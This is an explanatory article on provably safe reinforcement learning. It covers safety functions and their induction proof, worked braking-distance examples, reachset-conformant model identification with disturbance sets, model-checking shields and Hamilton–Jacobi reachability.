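# Verified safety functions in reinforcement learning: the cost of modelling the system and verifying perception

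## What a safety function is and what it must guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives the current state of its surroundings (for a car, its speed and the distance to whatever is ahead), picks an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to maximize the total reward over time.

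Provably safe reinforcement learning pairs the policy with a safety function, which takes a state and an action and returns 1 if there is a proof that the action is safe, and 0 if there isn't. The policy can then be anything, even untrained, as long as the system executes only actions for which the function returns 1.

### Why trial and error needs a guard

An agent has to try actions to find out what they do. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, gives this exploration as one reason why ordinary reinforcement learning offers no safety guarantee, either during learning or afterwards. Much of the theory of exploration assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) objects that most physical systems would break before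 the agent had explored much. A wrecked car cannot return to its earlier state, and *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) counts such "fatal states" among the things that break the assumption. Without ergodicity, according to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent could lose a great deal by either trying it or skipping it. The negative results in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) suggest that greater capability alone will not solve this problem. They hold for very general environments, and the paper concludes that the problem is fundamental.

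In a simulated car-racing task in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a strong standard algorithm spent roughly 50,000 time steps mistakenly driving on the grass before it reached its best score. The finished policy still drove on the grass sometimes, because its training had maximised only reward. These mistakes did no harm because the car was simulated.

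Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens does not guarantee safety. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects the idea that safety is just another reward term, because a violation may be very rare and still catastrophic, and may be unacceptable even during training. The penalty is also part of the same sum as the reward, so enough reward can outweigh it. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports what looks like an example. On a simulated hopping robot, the penalty-based method TRPO-Lag had the most violations of all the methods compared, and it collected more reward because it did not keep to the constraints.

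One could instead train by any means available and then test until satisfied. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out what that would take. Human drivers cause about one fatal accident per million hours, and the three Mobileye researchers think society will ask machines to be a thousand times better. Evidence for a rate of one in 10⁹ hours takes on the order of 10⁹ hours of driving, or thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning software restarts the count. Even that much driving leaves a good deal of doubt. They prove that a system with accident probability p per hour gets through 1/p hours without a single accident with probability at least e⁻², about 13.5 per cent. (For small p the actual figure is nearer 37 per cent.)

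A robot may also have a collision-free record because people avoid it. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) examined robots that had guided visitors around museums and exhibitions without noticeable collisions. He showed that all of their collision-avoidance methods could steer them into situations where a crash was unavoidable. He conjectures, and admits this is provocative, that there were no collisions because the visitors got out of the way.

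### Soft, probabilistic and hard

*Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), sorts the different meanings of "safe" reinforcement learning by strength. A safety requirement can be written as a constraint function c that is at most 0 whenever the system meets the requirement. For a car approaching an obstacle, c could be the negative of the remaining gap.

A soft constraint only encourages the agent to keep c ≤ 0. The designer either adds a penalty to the objective or limits the expected total cost over a whole run: E[Σ c] ≤ d, where the sum runs over the time steps and d is a budget. In the second version, c usually counts violations. With a cost of 1 per collision and a budget of 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. The agent may also exceed the budget while it is still learning. In the benchmark *CRAX* (2026),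 on a task with a simulated humanoid, all but one of the constrained methods exceeded their cost budget during training, though all of them kept to it at the end. The advantage of soft constraints is that they require no model of the system. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) recommends them for settings where unsafe actions do no great damage.

A probabilistic guarantee requires Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p at each time step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a cost budget can imply this constraint, with a suitable choice of cost, but is not equivalent to it. Even a high p can allow frequent violations. A car that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so p = 0.9999 still allows an average of 3.6 violations an hour.

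Small risks can also accumulate when each step is checked separately. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the chance of disaster must stay below 0.1 over four steps, and any policy that takes a certain risky action at most once meets that limit. If a checker tests at each step whether the agent could still meet the limit from then on, it will allow the risky action, because the agent could behave perfectly afterwards. It will allow the action again at the next step for the same reason, so the agent can take the risk every time and violate the limit.

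A hard guarantee requires c ≤ 0 at every step. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) apply this condition to every time step and every starting state in a given set. Krasowski and colleagues require it during training as well as in use. If the risk at each step is zero, the risk over the whole run is also zero, so approving actions one step at a time can guarantee safety for the whole run. The proof below relies on this. A hard guarantee also requires bounds on every modelling error, measurement error and disturbance. Krasowski and colleagues consider probabilistic methods a better fit when nobody can establish those bounds. Most of the field still uses soft constraints, which, as Yun and colleagues note, provide no formal guarantee for the learned policy.

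Even a hard guarantee covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask only that it never cause an accident. If the obstacle stands still, the requirement does not need to distinguish between causing a collision and being in one.

### The definitions and the proposition

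The definitions here follow Krasowski and colleagues. The safe set contains every state that meets all the safety requirements. (A warning for anyone who also reads control theory: *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls this the constraint set, and keeps "safe set" for a smaller set of states that the controller can keep the system inside.)

The safety function φ(s, a) returns 1 if action a is verified as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. It may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The verified actions in a state are therefore a subset of the safe actions there, and often a much smaller one. A state is provably safe if it has at least one verified action.

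A safety function must return 1 only for safe actions or states, and it should not reject too many safe ones by returning 0. The share of safe actions or states that it rejects is its conservatism. A function that returns 0 for everything never accepts an unsafe action, but it is useless because it leaves no provably safe state to start from.

When may φ return 1? Two conditions must hold for every state that the system could reach by taking action a in state s:

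- the new state lies in the safe set;
- the new state has at least one verified action of its own.

The proof has to cover every state an action could lead to, because wind, friction or a slow actuator can make the same action turn out differently.

From this, Krasowski and colleagues derive the proposition that the whole approach depends on: if the system starts in a provably safe state, some sequence of verified actions keeps it in the safe set until the episode ends.

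The proof is by induction. The starting state is provably safe, so it lies in the safe set and has a verified action. If the system is in a provably safe state at step k and the agent takes any verified action, the first condition guarantees that every possible state at step k + 1 is in the safe set. The second condition guarantees that the new state has a verified action, so it is provably safe too, and the same argument applies to the next step.

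The proof holds whichever verified action the agent picks, and it doesn't depend on the reward, the neural network or how far training has progressed. The guarantee can therefore hold from the first step of learning, as long as something outside the policy replaces any unverified action it proposes with a verified one. The proposition shows that a verified action exists.

If the episode has a fixed length, its last state must be in the safe set but does not need a verified action of its own. A car heading for a wall at 20 m/s, one metre away when the episode ends, would therefore have completed a safe episode even though it could not stop in time. For a real car, the last state should be one in which it can stay, such as standing still.

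The second condition also makes the definition circular, since φ appears on both sides of it. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to resolve this. One is to compute beforehand a set of states in which some permitted action can always keep the system inside the set, and then check that the next state is in it. The other is to check, for each proposed action, that a known manoeuvre, such as braking a car to a halt, would then bring the system to a state where it stays safe permanently.

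### Why looking one step ahead fails

Without the second condition, a safety function that only checks whether the next state is collision-free can approve actions when a collision is already unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a stationary obstacle 10 m ahead, its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s every second, and it chooses a new action every 0.1 s. The car covers about 2 m in one step, so the check passes even if the proposed action is to accelerate. Even if the car brakes as hard as it can from the start, it cannot stop in time, yet the check passes five times in a row. At the sixth step no action passes, because the obstacle is 0.75 m away and the car is still doing 17 m/s. It hits the obstacle at about 60 km/h.

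Roboticists call such a situation an inevitable collision state, meaning that a collision eventually follows whatever trajectory the system takes (*Inevitable collision states*). LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the extreme example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. These states belong to the safe set as defined above because no collision has happened yet, but no action in them can prevent one. The set of such states also grows quickly with speed. A car with speed v and braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. With b = 6 m/s², that is 33.3 m from 20 m/s and 133.3 m from 40 m/s.

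Fraichard argues that when obstacles move, no fixed look-ahead time is enough in general, because the unavoidable collision may lie arbitrarily far in the future. When only the robot moves, it is enough to look ahead as far as the time it needs to stop. The car in front of a stationary obstacle is therefore about the easiest case.

### The braking car

The same car is travelling at v = 20 m/s, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 s. The brakes can always slow the car at 6 m/s² or more. A state is the car's speed and its gap to the obstacle, and the safe set contains the states in which the gap is not negative. Should φ accept the action?

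During the step the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m, and its speed rises to 20.2 m/s. If it then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops, it covers another 20.2²/12 = 34.0 m. So φ returns 1 if the gap is at least

2.01 + 20.2²/12 = 36.0 m,

and 0 otherwise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a formula for the smallest safe distance behind another car, and it gives the same 36.0 m with a response time of 0.1 s and a front car that is standing still.

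The same sum for other actions shows how φ narrows the choice as the obstacle comes closer:

| Proposed action at 20 m/s | Distance in the step | Braking distance afterwards | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.01 m | 34.0 m | 36.0 m |
| Hold speed | 2.00 m | 33.3 m | 35.3 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 1.97 m | 31.4 m | 33.3 m |

At 40 m the policy can do any of these. At 35 m it has to brake, but gentle braking of about 1 m/s² is enough. Below 33.3 m no verified action remains, and the state is no longer provably safe.

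This φ meets the second condition, that every accepted action leads to a state with a verified action of its own. After an accepted action, the remaining gap is at least v²/2b, where v is now the new speed. Full braking for one more step of length t covers vt − ½bt² and leaves a braking distance of (v − bt)²/2b. When the square is expanded, the terms in t cancel, so the two distances add up to exactly v²/2b, which fits in the gap. If the car stops partway through the step, the total is also v²/2b. Full braking is therefore always available as the next verified action, and standing still is available once the car has stopped, which completes the induction.

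The function is still conservative. If the brakes can actually deliver 8 m/s² on a dry road, accelerating would be safe from 27.5 m, but φ rejects it up to 36.0 m. It also does not account for steering. LaValle mentions that a robot moving in a plane can swerve around a small obstacle. Similarly, a car 30 m away with an empty lane beside it may be safe, but φ returns 0 because this has not been proved.

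A conservative safety function reduces performance somewhat, but one that wrongly returns 1 can cause a crash. The figure of 36.0 m rests on three assumptions, and the function could wrongly return 1 if any of them is false. The first is that the braking model is correct for this road and these tyres. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one whose predictions contain everything the real system might do, and say that provably safe reinforcement learning does not apply without one.

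It also assumes that little computation is needed. Here the computation was one line of arithmetic on two state variables, but Yun and colleagues (2026) present tasks with up to ten state variables as a range in which earlier provably safe methods struggle or become impractical.

The guarantee also depends on the sensors measuring the speed and the gap correctly. Brunke and colleagues leave state estimation out of their survey, and Krasowski and colleagues assume a fully observable state. If a camera places the obstacle 38 m away when it is 34 m away, φ accepts the acceleration, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 5 m/s even though it brakes as hard as its model predicts.

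## Building a model that covers the real system

The 36.0 m in the braking example depends on the brakes always delivering at least 6 m/s². If they deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the safety function φ still accepts the acceleration at a gap of 36.0 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 11.7 m/s (about 42 km/h) despite braking as hard as it can. The induction proof contains no mistake, but its assumption about the brakes is false on this road.

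Someone has to specify a numerical bound on the car's braking performance that holds for every stop it will ever make. Tests help find such a bound, but they cannot prove that it holds for every stop without a further assumption.

### Why data alone cannot rule out a fatal action

Suppose two cars are identical except for their brakes. The first can brake at up to 8 m/s². In the second, a brake line bursts if the car tries to brake harder than 3 m/s². An agent that has driven one of them for a year without braking harder than 3 m/s² would have the same records in either car. Its next choice depends only on those records, and perhaps on a random number, so it would brake at 5 m/s² with the same probability in both. Braking that hard for an obstacle would be correct in the first car but fatal in the second, because the brake line would burst.

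Neither a better learning algorithm nor more data of the same kind can prove that an untried action is safe. For any finite list of states and actions that the agent has tried, another possible system would produce the same results but make some untried action fatal. At the first step of training the list is empty, so any action could be fatal, including doing nothing. Without further assumptions, a safety function that must never accept an unsafe action would have to return 0 everywhere. It can return 1 for an action only if some assumption rules out the systems in which that action is fatal. This is why Krasowski and colleagues describe hard guarantees as the result of building prior knowledge of the system into the learning process.

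The assumption can be fairly weak. Suppose a car at 10 m/s brakes at 5.5 m/s² in a test and stops with 0.5 m to spare. Suppose also that this margin changes by at most 2 m for every 1 m/s² of change in braking. (At this speed, that holds for braking of 5 m/s² or more, because the stopping distance v²/2b changes at a rate of at most 10²/(2 × 5²) = 2 m per m/s².) Braking that differs from the tested value by δ m/s² then leaves a margin of at least 0.5 − 2δ m, which is not negative as long as δ is at most 0.25. From the same starting state, any braking between 5.25 and 5.75 m/s² is therefore safe, although only 5.5 m/s² was tested.

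The agent can next test 5.25 m/s², measure the new margin and repeat the calculation. The steps shrink with the margin, so the agent approaches the limit without crossing it. Several methods in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues expand a set of safe states in a similar way, often starting from a small, conservative set that the user supplies.

This procedure needs a safe action to start from and a Lipschitz constant, the figure of 2 m per m/s². The steepest change between any two tests gives a lower bound on the constant, but no number of tests can give an upper bound. In the car with the weak brake line, the margin drops from safe to catastrophic at a single point, so no finite constant is correct.

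### What uncertain brakes cost

An engineer might know only a range, say that the brakes deliver between 4 and 8 m/s² depending on the road, the tyres and the load. The safety function must then assume the worst value in the range. At 20 m/s, it accepts an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 s only if the gap is at least

2.01 + 20.2²/(2 × 4) = 53.0 m,

compared with 36.0 m when the brakes are certain to deliver 6 m/s². The extra 17 m is the price of not knowing the brakes better. On a dry day, when they deliver 8 m/s², φ now rejects a safe acceleration over a stretch of more than 25 m.

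| Braking the car can rely on | Gap needed to accelerate at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 70.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 53.0 m |
| 5 m/s² | 42.8 m |
| 6 m/s² | 36.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 27.5 m |

The first improvements in assured braking save the most distance. Raising it from 4 to 5 m/s² saves 10 m, while raising it from 6 to 8 m/s² saves less.

The agent can collect some of the evidence itself by testing the brakes far from the obstacle, where a disappointing result does no harm. If braking of at least 4 m/s² is assured, the agent can make an emergency stop from 20 m/s at a gap of 60 m and measure the deceleration the brakes deliver on that road on that day. It must still assume how well they will work in rain the next day.

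### From recorded tests to a disturbance set

An ordinary model is no use for this purpose, however accurate it is. Engineers usually fit a model by making its average error small, so a real stop is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the prediction. A safety function needs a limit on how much longer it can be. The remedy is to keep a simple model and add a disturbance set, a bounded set from which all differences between the model and the real system are assumed to come. The procedure is as follows:

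1. Choose a simple model, for example one in which the car slows at exactly the rate that the controller commands.
2. Add an unknown disturbance that can take any value in a bounded set at every time step, and usually a second one for measurement error.
3. Run tests on the real system and record the starting state, the inputs and the measured outputs.
4. For every test and every time step, compute the reachable set, which contains everything the model could produce at that moment, and check that the measurement lies inside it.
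5. If any measurement lies outside, enlarge the disturbance set by as little as possible until they all fit.

The last step enlarges the disturbance set as little as possible because a larger set makes the reachable sets larger, and φ then rejects more actions. An older family of methods fixes the size of the uncertainty beforehand and searches for model parameters that agree with the data. Lützow and Althoff (2024) point out in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that there may be no parameters that fit if the guessed size is too small, and far too many if it is too large.

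A model that passes the check in step 4 for every conceivable test is reachset-conformant. Write S_T for the real system and S_M for the model. A test case m consists of a starting state and a sequence of inputs, and Y(S, m, k) is the set of outputs that system S could produce at step k of that test. The model is reachset-conformant if

Y(S_T, m, k) ⊆ Y(S_M, m, k) for all possible test cases m and all steps k.

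Suppose a model's possible outputs include every output the real system can produce. Then if no output of the model is a collision, no output of the real system is a collision. Lützow and Althoff cite a proof that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety results from the model to the system. But nobody can compute every possible output of a real machine, so in practice the model is checked against measurements, and the check covers only the recorded tests.

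Programs for computing reachable sets usually return a set somewhat larger than the true one. A measurement may fall inside the computed set only because of this excess. If the safety proof then uses a more precise program, it may leave out behaviour that the real system has already shown. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the program used for the proof to overestimate the set by at least as much as the one used for the check.

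Reachset conformance constrains the model at each moment separately. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) illustrates this with a pendulum whose measured angle is either +a at two successive steps or −a at both. A model that also allows +a followed by −a has the same reachable sets, although the real pendulum never moves like that. This does not matter for collision avoidance, because the requirement applies to each moment separately. Stricter relations require the model to reproduce whole sequences of outputs, or of both outputs and states. They allow proofs of more complicated properties, but the strictest one made the sets about 1.7 times as large in each dimension in a simulated quadrotor experiment.

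### Why finding the smallest set is a linear program

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, prove that finding the smallest disturbance set for a given linear model is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the quantity to be minimized and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard solvers find the best solution to such problems even when there are very many constraints.

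The output of a linear system is the sum of what the model would produce without disturbances and what the disturbances contribute, and the disturbances' contribution does not depend on the inputs. Subtracting the undisturbed prediction from every measurement therefore leaves only the errors. At a given time step, the errors from all the tests must fit into the same set, however different the tests were.

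Liu and colleagues describe the sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and several directions, and it contains every point reachable from the centre by moving at most a given length along each direction. In the plane, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. If the engineer fixes the directions, the unknowns are the centre and the lengths. Changing a length moves each face in proportion to the change without tilting it, so the condition that an error lies inside the zonotope is a list of linear inequalities, one for each face. The size of the reachable set, measured as the total side length of a box around it, is also linear in the lengths.

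One can solve the problem by hand when there is only one unknown. Suppose the controller commands a deceleration of 6 m/s², so that without a disturbance the car loses 0.6 m/s in each 0.1 s step. If the disturbance can raise or lower the deceleration by up to α, the speed can be off by at most 0.1kα after k steps. A speed error of e after k steps therefore requires α ≥ |e|/(0.1k), and the smallest suitable α is the largest value of |e|/(0.1k) over all tests and steps. If the car loses 5.2, 5.6 and 6.3 m/s in the first second of three tests, the largest error after these 10 steps is 0.8 m/s, so α = 0.8 m/s². The safety function can then use a minimum deceleration of 5.2 m/s², and the required gap is 41.2 m.

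Suppose the brakes take a moment to grip, and the car loses only 0.3 m/s in the first step instead of 0.6. Covering this 0.3 m/s error requires α = 3. Because the disturbance can take its worst value at every step, the model then allows for a car that brakes at only 3 m/s² all the way to standstill, and the required gap rises to 70.0 m. Adding a 0.05 s delay to the model instead would account for the same measurement and increase the gap by only about one metre. The disturbance set can cover anything the model leaves out, but this can increase the required gap much more than modelling the effect directly.

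When the model's parameters, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, are also unknown, the problem is no longer linear. An outer search tries different parameters, and for each choice a linear program finds the smallest set. The search may miss the best parameters, but the result still covers every recorded test because the last linear program requires it. Lützow and Althoff extend the method to systems with unknown dynamics and to nonlinear models, which they approximate by a linear one around the expected course of each test. Ignoring the error in this approximation is risky. When Lützow and colleagues left this error uncorrected under the strictest relation on the simulated quadrotor, the share of tests that the model could reproduce fell from about 90 to 70 per cent as the disturbances grew.

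### Experiments on real robots

Liu and colleagues applied the method to an industrial-style robot arm with six joints. The arm followed random trajectories for 33 minutes and 20 seconds while the controller took a measurement every 4 milliseconds. They treated almost every measurement as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 test cases per joint. They computed disturbance sets for six models of increasing detail. The models ranged from one with only the mechanics of the joint to one that also included the one-step communication delays and the observer, software that estimates the joint's speed from its position.

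The bound on the first joint's acceleration disturbance was 2.20 rad/s² with the simplest model and 0.76 rad/s² with the most detailed one. The measure of the reachable sets' overall size fell by a factor of almost 15. All six models covered all the recorded data, and each took seconds to compute.

Liu and colleagues next let an optimizer choose the gains of the joint controllers, which determine how strongly a joint reacts to an error. After choosing gains with the current model, they ran the robot and checked whether the new measurements still fit the model. If they didn't, the team identified the disturbance set again and repeated the process. The models without the delay failed. For the first joint, the optimizer chose a controller about five times as fast with the simplest model as with the most detailed one. Such high gains made the real robot unstable, and the new measurements required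 disturbance sets so large that the optimizer found no acceptable controller in the second round. Only the most detailed model passed the check for all six joints at the first attempt.

The simple models had covered almost half a million tests per joint, but those tests used a robot under a moderate, hand-tuned controller, and the data included no unstable motion. Liu and colleagues add that reachset conformance does not transfer stability from a model to the real system, and that deliberately provoking instability could endanger the robot and its operator. Reinforcement learning is open to the same problem, since an agent in training also explores behaviour that nobody has tried.

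Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, tested whether a model built from impacts at some speeds also covers impacts at others. They had a robot arm with three joints strike a wooden board and measured its position and the contact force a thousand times a second. From five impacts at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s, they built a model with one set of equations for free motion and another for contact. The model covered all the measurements at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s. It did not cover the impacts at 0.25 m/s, where the force was large enough to tilt the robot's mounting. After they added one test at 0.25 m/s, the new model covered all five impacts at that speed.

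The model worked between the tested speeds and failed beyond them. The success in between is encouraging, but the method doesn't guarantee it. If the arm had resonated at 0.15 m/s, the ten original tests might not have shown it.

The one extra test also raised the bound on the contact force error from about 154 N to 240 N, which leaves little margin for proving that the force stays below 300 N, the paper's example threshold. An engineer can recover some precision by giving force more weight than position in the linear program. With the original ten tests, doubling the weight on force reduced its error bound to 89 N but made the position less precise. Both models contain the recorded behaviour, so an engineer can check positions with the originally weighted model and forces with the reweighted one.

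The robots were designed for impacts of up to 0.2 m/s, and Tang and Althoff warn that faster impacts can damage them. More generally, engineers are often reluctant to run the tests that would extend a model furthest, because those tests could damage the system.

### What finite data can guarantee

According to Lützow and colleagues, nobody can certify exact conformance from finite data. One can, however, bound the coverage, the probability that the model will contain the next test.

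When α is the only unknown, the worst of n braking tests determines it, so a new test falls outside the model only if it is worse than all the others. If all n + 1 tests come independently from the same conditions, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the new test falls outside the model is at most 1/(n + 1), or 1 per cent after 99 tests. With d unknown lengths, at most d tests determine the solution, and the average coverage is at least 1 − d/(n + 1).

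An average allows for unlucky sets of tests, so Lützow and colleagues also give a bound with a stated confidence. The coverage is at least 1 − ε with a confidence of at least

1 − Σ (n choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where i runs from 0 to d − 1.

The pendulum model has five unknown lengths. With 500 tests, it covers at least 95 per cent of new tests, with a confidence above 99.9999 per cent. Covering 98 per cent with the same confidence requires about 1,160 tests.

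A more flexible disturbance set weakens these guarantees because it has more unknowns, which makes d larger. On recorded data from a large KUKA industrial robot, full flexibility would have required at least 24 unknowns, and with 200 tests the guaranteed average coverage would have been about 88 per cent. Lützow and colleagues used engineering knowledge to cut the unknowns to seven, which raised the guarantee to about 97 per cent. In the experiment, the models covered about 98 per cent of unseen tests.

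These are good results for a model, but they fall far short of a hard guarantee. The tests in the pendulum experiment lasted half a second. A system that runs for an hour goes through 7,200 such periods, and 98 per cent coverage would allow 144 of them to fall outside the model. The safety proof would not apply to those 144, though not all of them would end in an accident. Under the bound, reducing the average share of periods outside the model to one in a billion requires about a billion tests for each unknown. Similarly large numbers made it impractical to test a self-driving car to the required standard.

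The assumption of independent tests under unchanged conditions is also hard to satisfy. Liu and colleagues' half a million test cases overlap almost completely, so they are not independent. Lützow and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold if operating conditions change. In reinforcement learning, conditions change with every policy update, because each update alters which states the system visits and which actions it takes there.

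A disturbance bound can also be learned with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the model's error at each point and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. The resulting band is narrow where there are many measurements and wide where there are few, so the agent can act boldly in familiar states and cautiously elsewhere. A single disturbance set, by contrast, has to be as wide everywhere as it is in the worst place. But a normal distribution is unbounded, so no finite band covers every possible error. At each point, the error has a 0.27 per cent chance of falling outside a band of three standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Even these percentages are correct only if the true error is as smooth as the designer assumed, so the method still depends on prior knowledge.

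The proof of a hard guarantee always assumes that the disturbance set includes everything the system will do, which no test has established. Engineers can support the assumption with physical limits, inspections and an extra margin, and a monitor can compare predictions with measurements during operation.

### Other road users

Other drivers are less predictable than brakes, which behave within fairly narrow physical limits. A conformant model of another driver would have to include everything the driver might do, such as swerving across the centre line. Within a few seconds, the reachable set of an oncoming car would cover the whole width of the road. The safety function would then have to reject every action, even stopping, because the oncoming car could still hit a stationary one.

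Krasowski and colleagues report that the safety requirement is often weakened to legal or passive safety, which permit collisions that others made inevitable. Under legal safety, the agent must avoid every collision that would be its fault, and the model typically assumes that other road users obey the traffic rules. Passive safety usually requires the robot to have stopped by the time any collision happens.

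Such assumptions can greatly reduce the required gap. Suppose the obstacle is another car, also travelling at 20 m/s. If it might stop dead at any moment, the required gap is 36.0 m, just as for a stationary obstacle. If the model limits the front car's braking to 8 m/s², that car will travel at least another 20²/16 = 25 m before it stops, and a gap of 11.0 m is enough. If the car in front then hits a fallen tree and stops dead, the car behind runs into it at about 62 km/h. The proof is still valid because the model excludes such a sudden stop.

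## Computing the safe states in advance

For the braking car, the provably safe states are those where the gap is at least v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the braking that the car can rely on. Few systems have such a formula. For a drone in gusty wind or a robot arm with six joints, a program has to compute a control-invariant set from the model and its disturbance set. This is a set of states that some permitted control can keep the system inside forever. If the program computes the set before the agent starts, the safety function φ only has to check during operation that every outcome of an action lies in it.

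Engineers use four main methods: model checking, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, zonotopes and barrier functions. In practice, they differ most in how fast the required computation grows with the number of state variables.

### Shields from model checking

If the system has a finite number of states, a program can go through all of them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats the task as a game for two players. In each state the agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent then picks one of the outcomes that the model allows. The opponent represents the wind, the friction and everything else in the disturbance set, and it plays to cause an accident. The algorithm works backwards from the accidents:

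1. Mark every state that violates a safety requirement as dangerous.
2. Mark every further state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent has a reply that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

Every state left unmarked has at least one action whose outcomes are all unmarked, so the agent can stay out of danger forever. A shield is a safety filter that permits only such actions.

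Suppose a toy car has speeds from 0 to 3 and drives along a row of cells that ends at an obstacle. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and it then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. If it moves at all, the opponent may push it one cell further. The first round of step 2 marks speed 3 with a gap of two cells or fewer, because even after braking to speed 2 the car may move three cells. It also marks speed 2 with a gap of one cell or none. The second round adds speed 3 with a gap of three or four cells, because braking could leave the car at speed 2 with a gap of at most one cell. The third round adds nothing. The car therefore needs at least five free cells at speed 3 and two at speed 2, and at speed 1 it can always stop.

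The running time is linear in the size of the graph of states and transitions, but the graph may be too large to build. Leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, makes it smaller. According to the overview, the best current shields handle environments with billions of states. Krasowski and colleagues, however, consider the method suitable only for small discrete state spaces. They are referring to requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A program must first convert these requirements into an automaton, and the computation this takes can grow exponentially.

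To use the method on a continuous system, an engineer must divide the states into cells. The guarantee holds only if the graph includes every cell that the real system might reach from anywhere in the current one, and with coarse cells this can make the result useless. Suppose the speed cells are 1 m/s wide and the car brakes at 6 m/s² for 0.1 s. A car at 19.9 m/s slows to 19.3 m/s, which is still in the cell from 19 to 20. The graph records only the cell, so at the next step the opponent may assume 19.9 m/s again, and in the graph the car never slows down. The algorithm would then mark every state with a moving car as dangerous. Cells of 0.6 m/s or less avoid this, because each step of full braking then takes the car into a lower cell. Rounding the gap to 1 m cells can also lose up to 1 m at each of the 34 steps of a stop from 20 m/s, which could double the required gap.

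A shield can also use probabilities instead of an opponent. For each state, the program computes the lowest achievable probability of an accident within a fixed number of steps, and the shield permits an action if this probability stays within a threshold. In the overview's demonstration, a simulated drone delivers a package among buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5 per cent chance of pushing it off course. With a threshold of zero over 20 steps, the drone took a long detour around the buildings. With thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent, it flew between them, learned faster and earned more reward. The guarantee is only probabilistic, and the risk can accumulate over a run, as described earlier.

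### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A shield's algorithm only records whether a state is dangerous. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a number V(s) for each state: the smallest safety margin the system will ever have from s onwards if it always takes the best action. Let h(s) be the margin in the state itself, which for the car is the gap. Then

V(s) = min( h(s), max over a of V(s′) ),

where s′ is the next state after action a. The smallest margin over the whole future is either the present one or the best that the system can still secure from the next step on. If V(s) is at least 0, the system can stay safe.

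With a disturbance d, the agent has to choose first and the worst disturbance follows:

V(s) = min( h(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′) ).

Since V appears on both sides of the equation, the program starts with V = h at every point of a grid and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. After k rounds, V is the smallest margin within the next k steps. For the car that was 10 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, V is still 0.75 m after five rounds, so a safety check that looked only five steps ahead would wrongly count that state as safe. V falls to −0.92 m after six rounds and settles at −23.3 m after 34, which means the car would overshoot by 23.3 m if the obstacle were not solid.

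The final value for the car is the gap minus v²/(2b). At 20 m/s with a gap of 36.0 m and a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², the value is 2.7 m. If the brakes may deliver anything between 4 and 8 m/s², the minimum over d occurs at 4 m/s², and V drops to −14 m. The safety function accepts an action if V(s′) is at least 0 for every possible disturbance.

In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation,

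∂V/∂t + max over a of min over d of ∇V·f(s, a, d) = 0,

where f gives the rate of change of the state and ∇V is the gradient of V, so that ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. A program integrates the equation backwards in time from V = h. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, keep the smaller of the old and the new value at every grid point after each step, so a state that has once become unsafe stays unsafe.

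The method's great advantage is that it works for nonlinear systems and for safe sets of any shape, including sets with holes or separate pieces. It also finds all the safe states, apart from grid error, so it adds hardly any conservatism.

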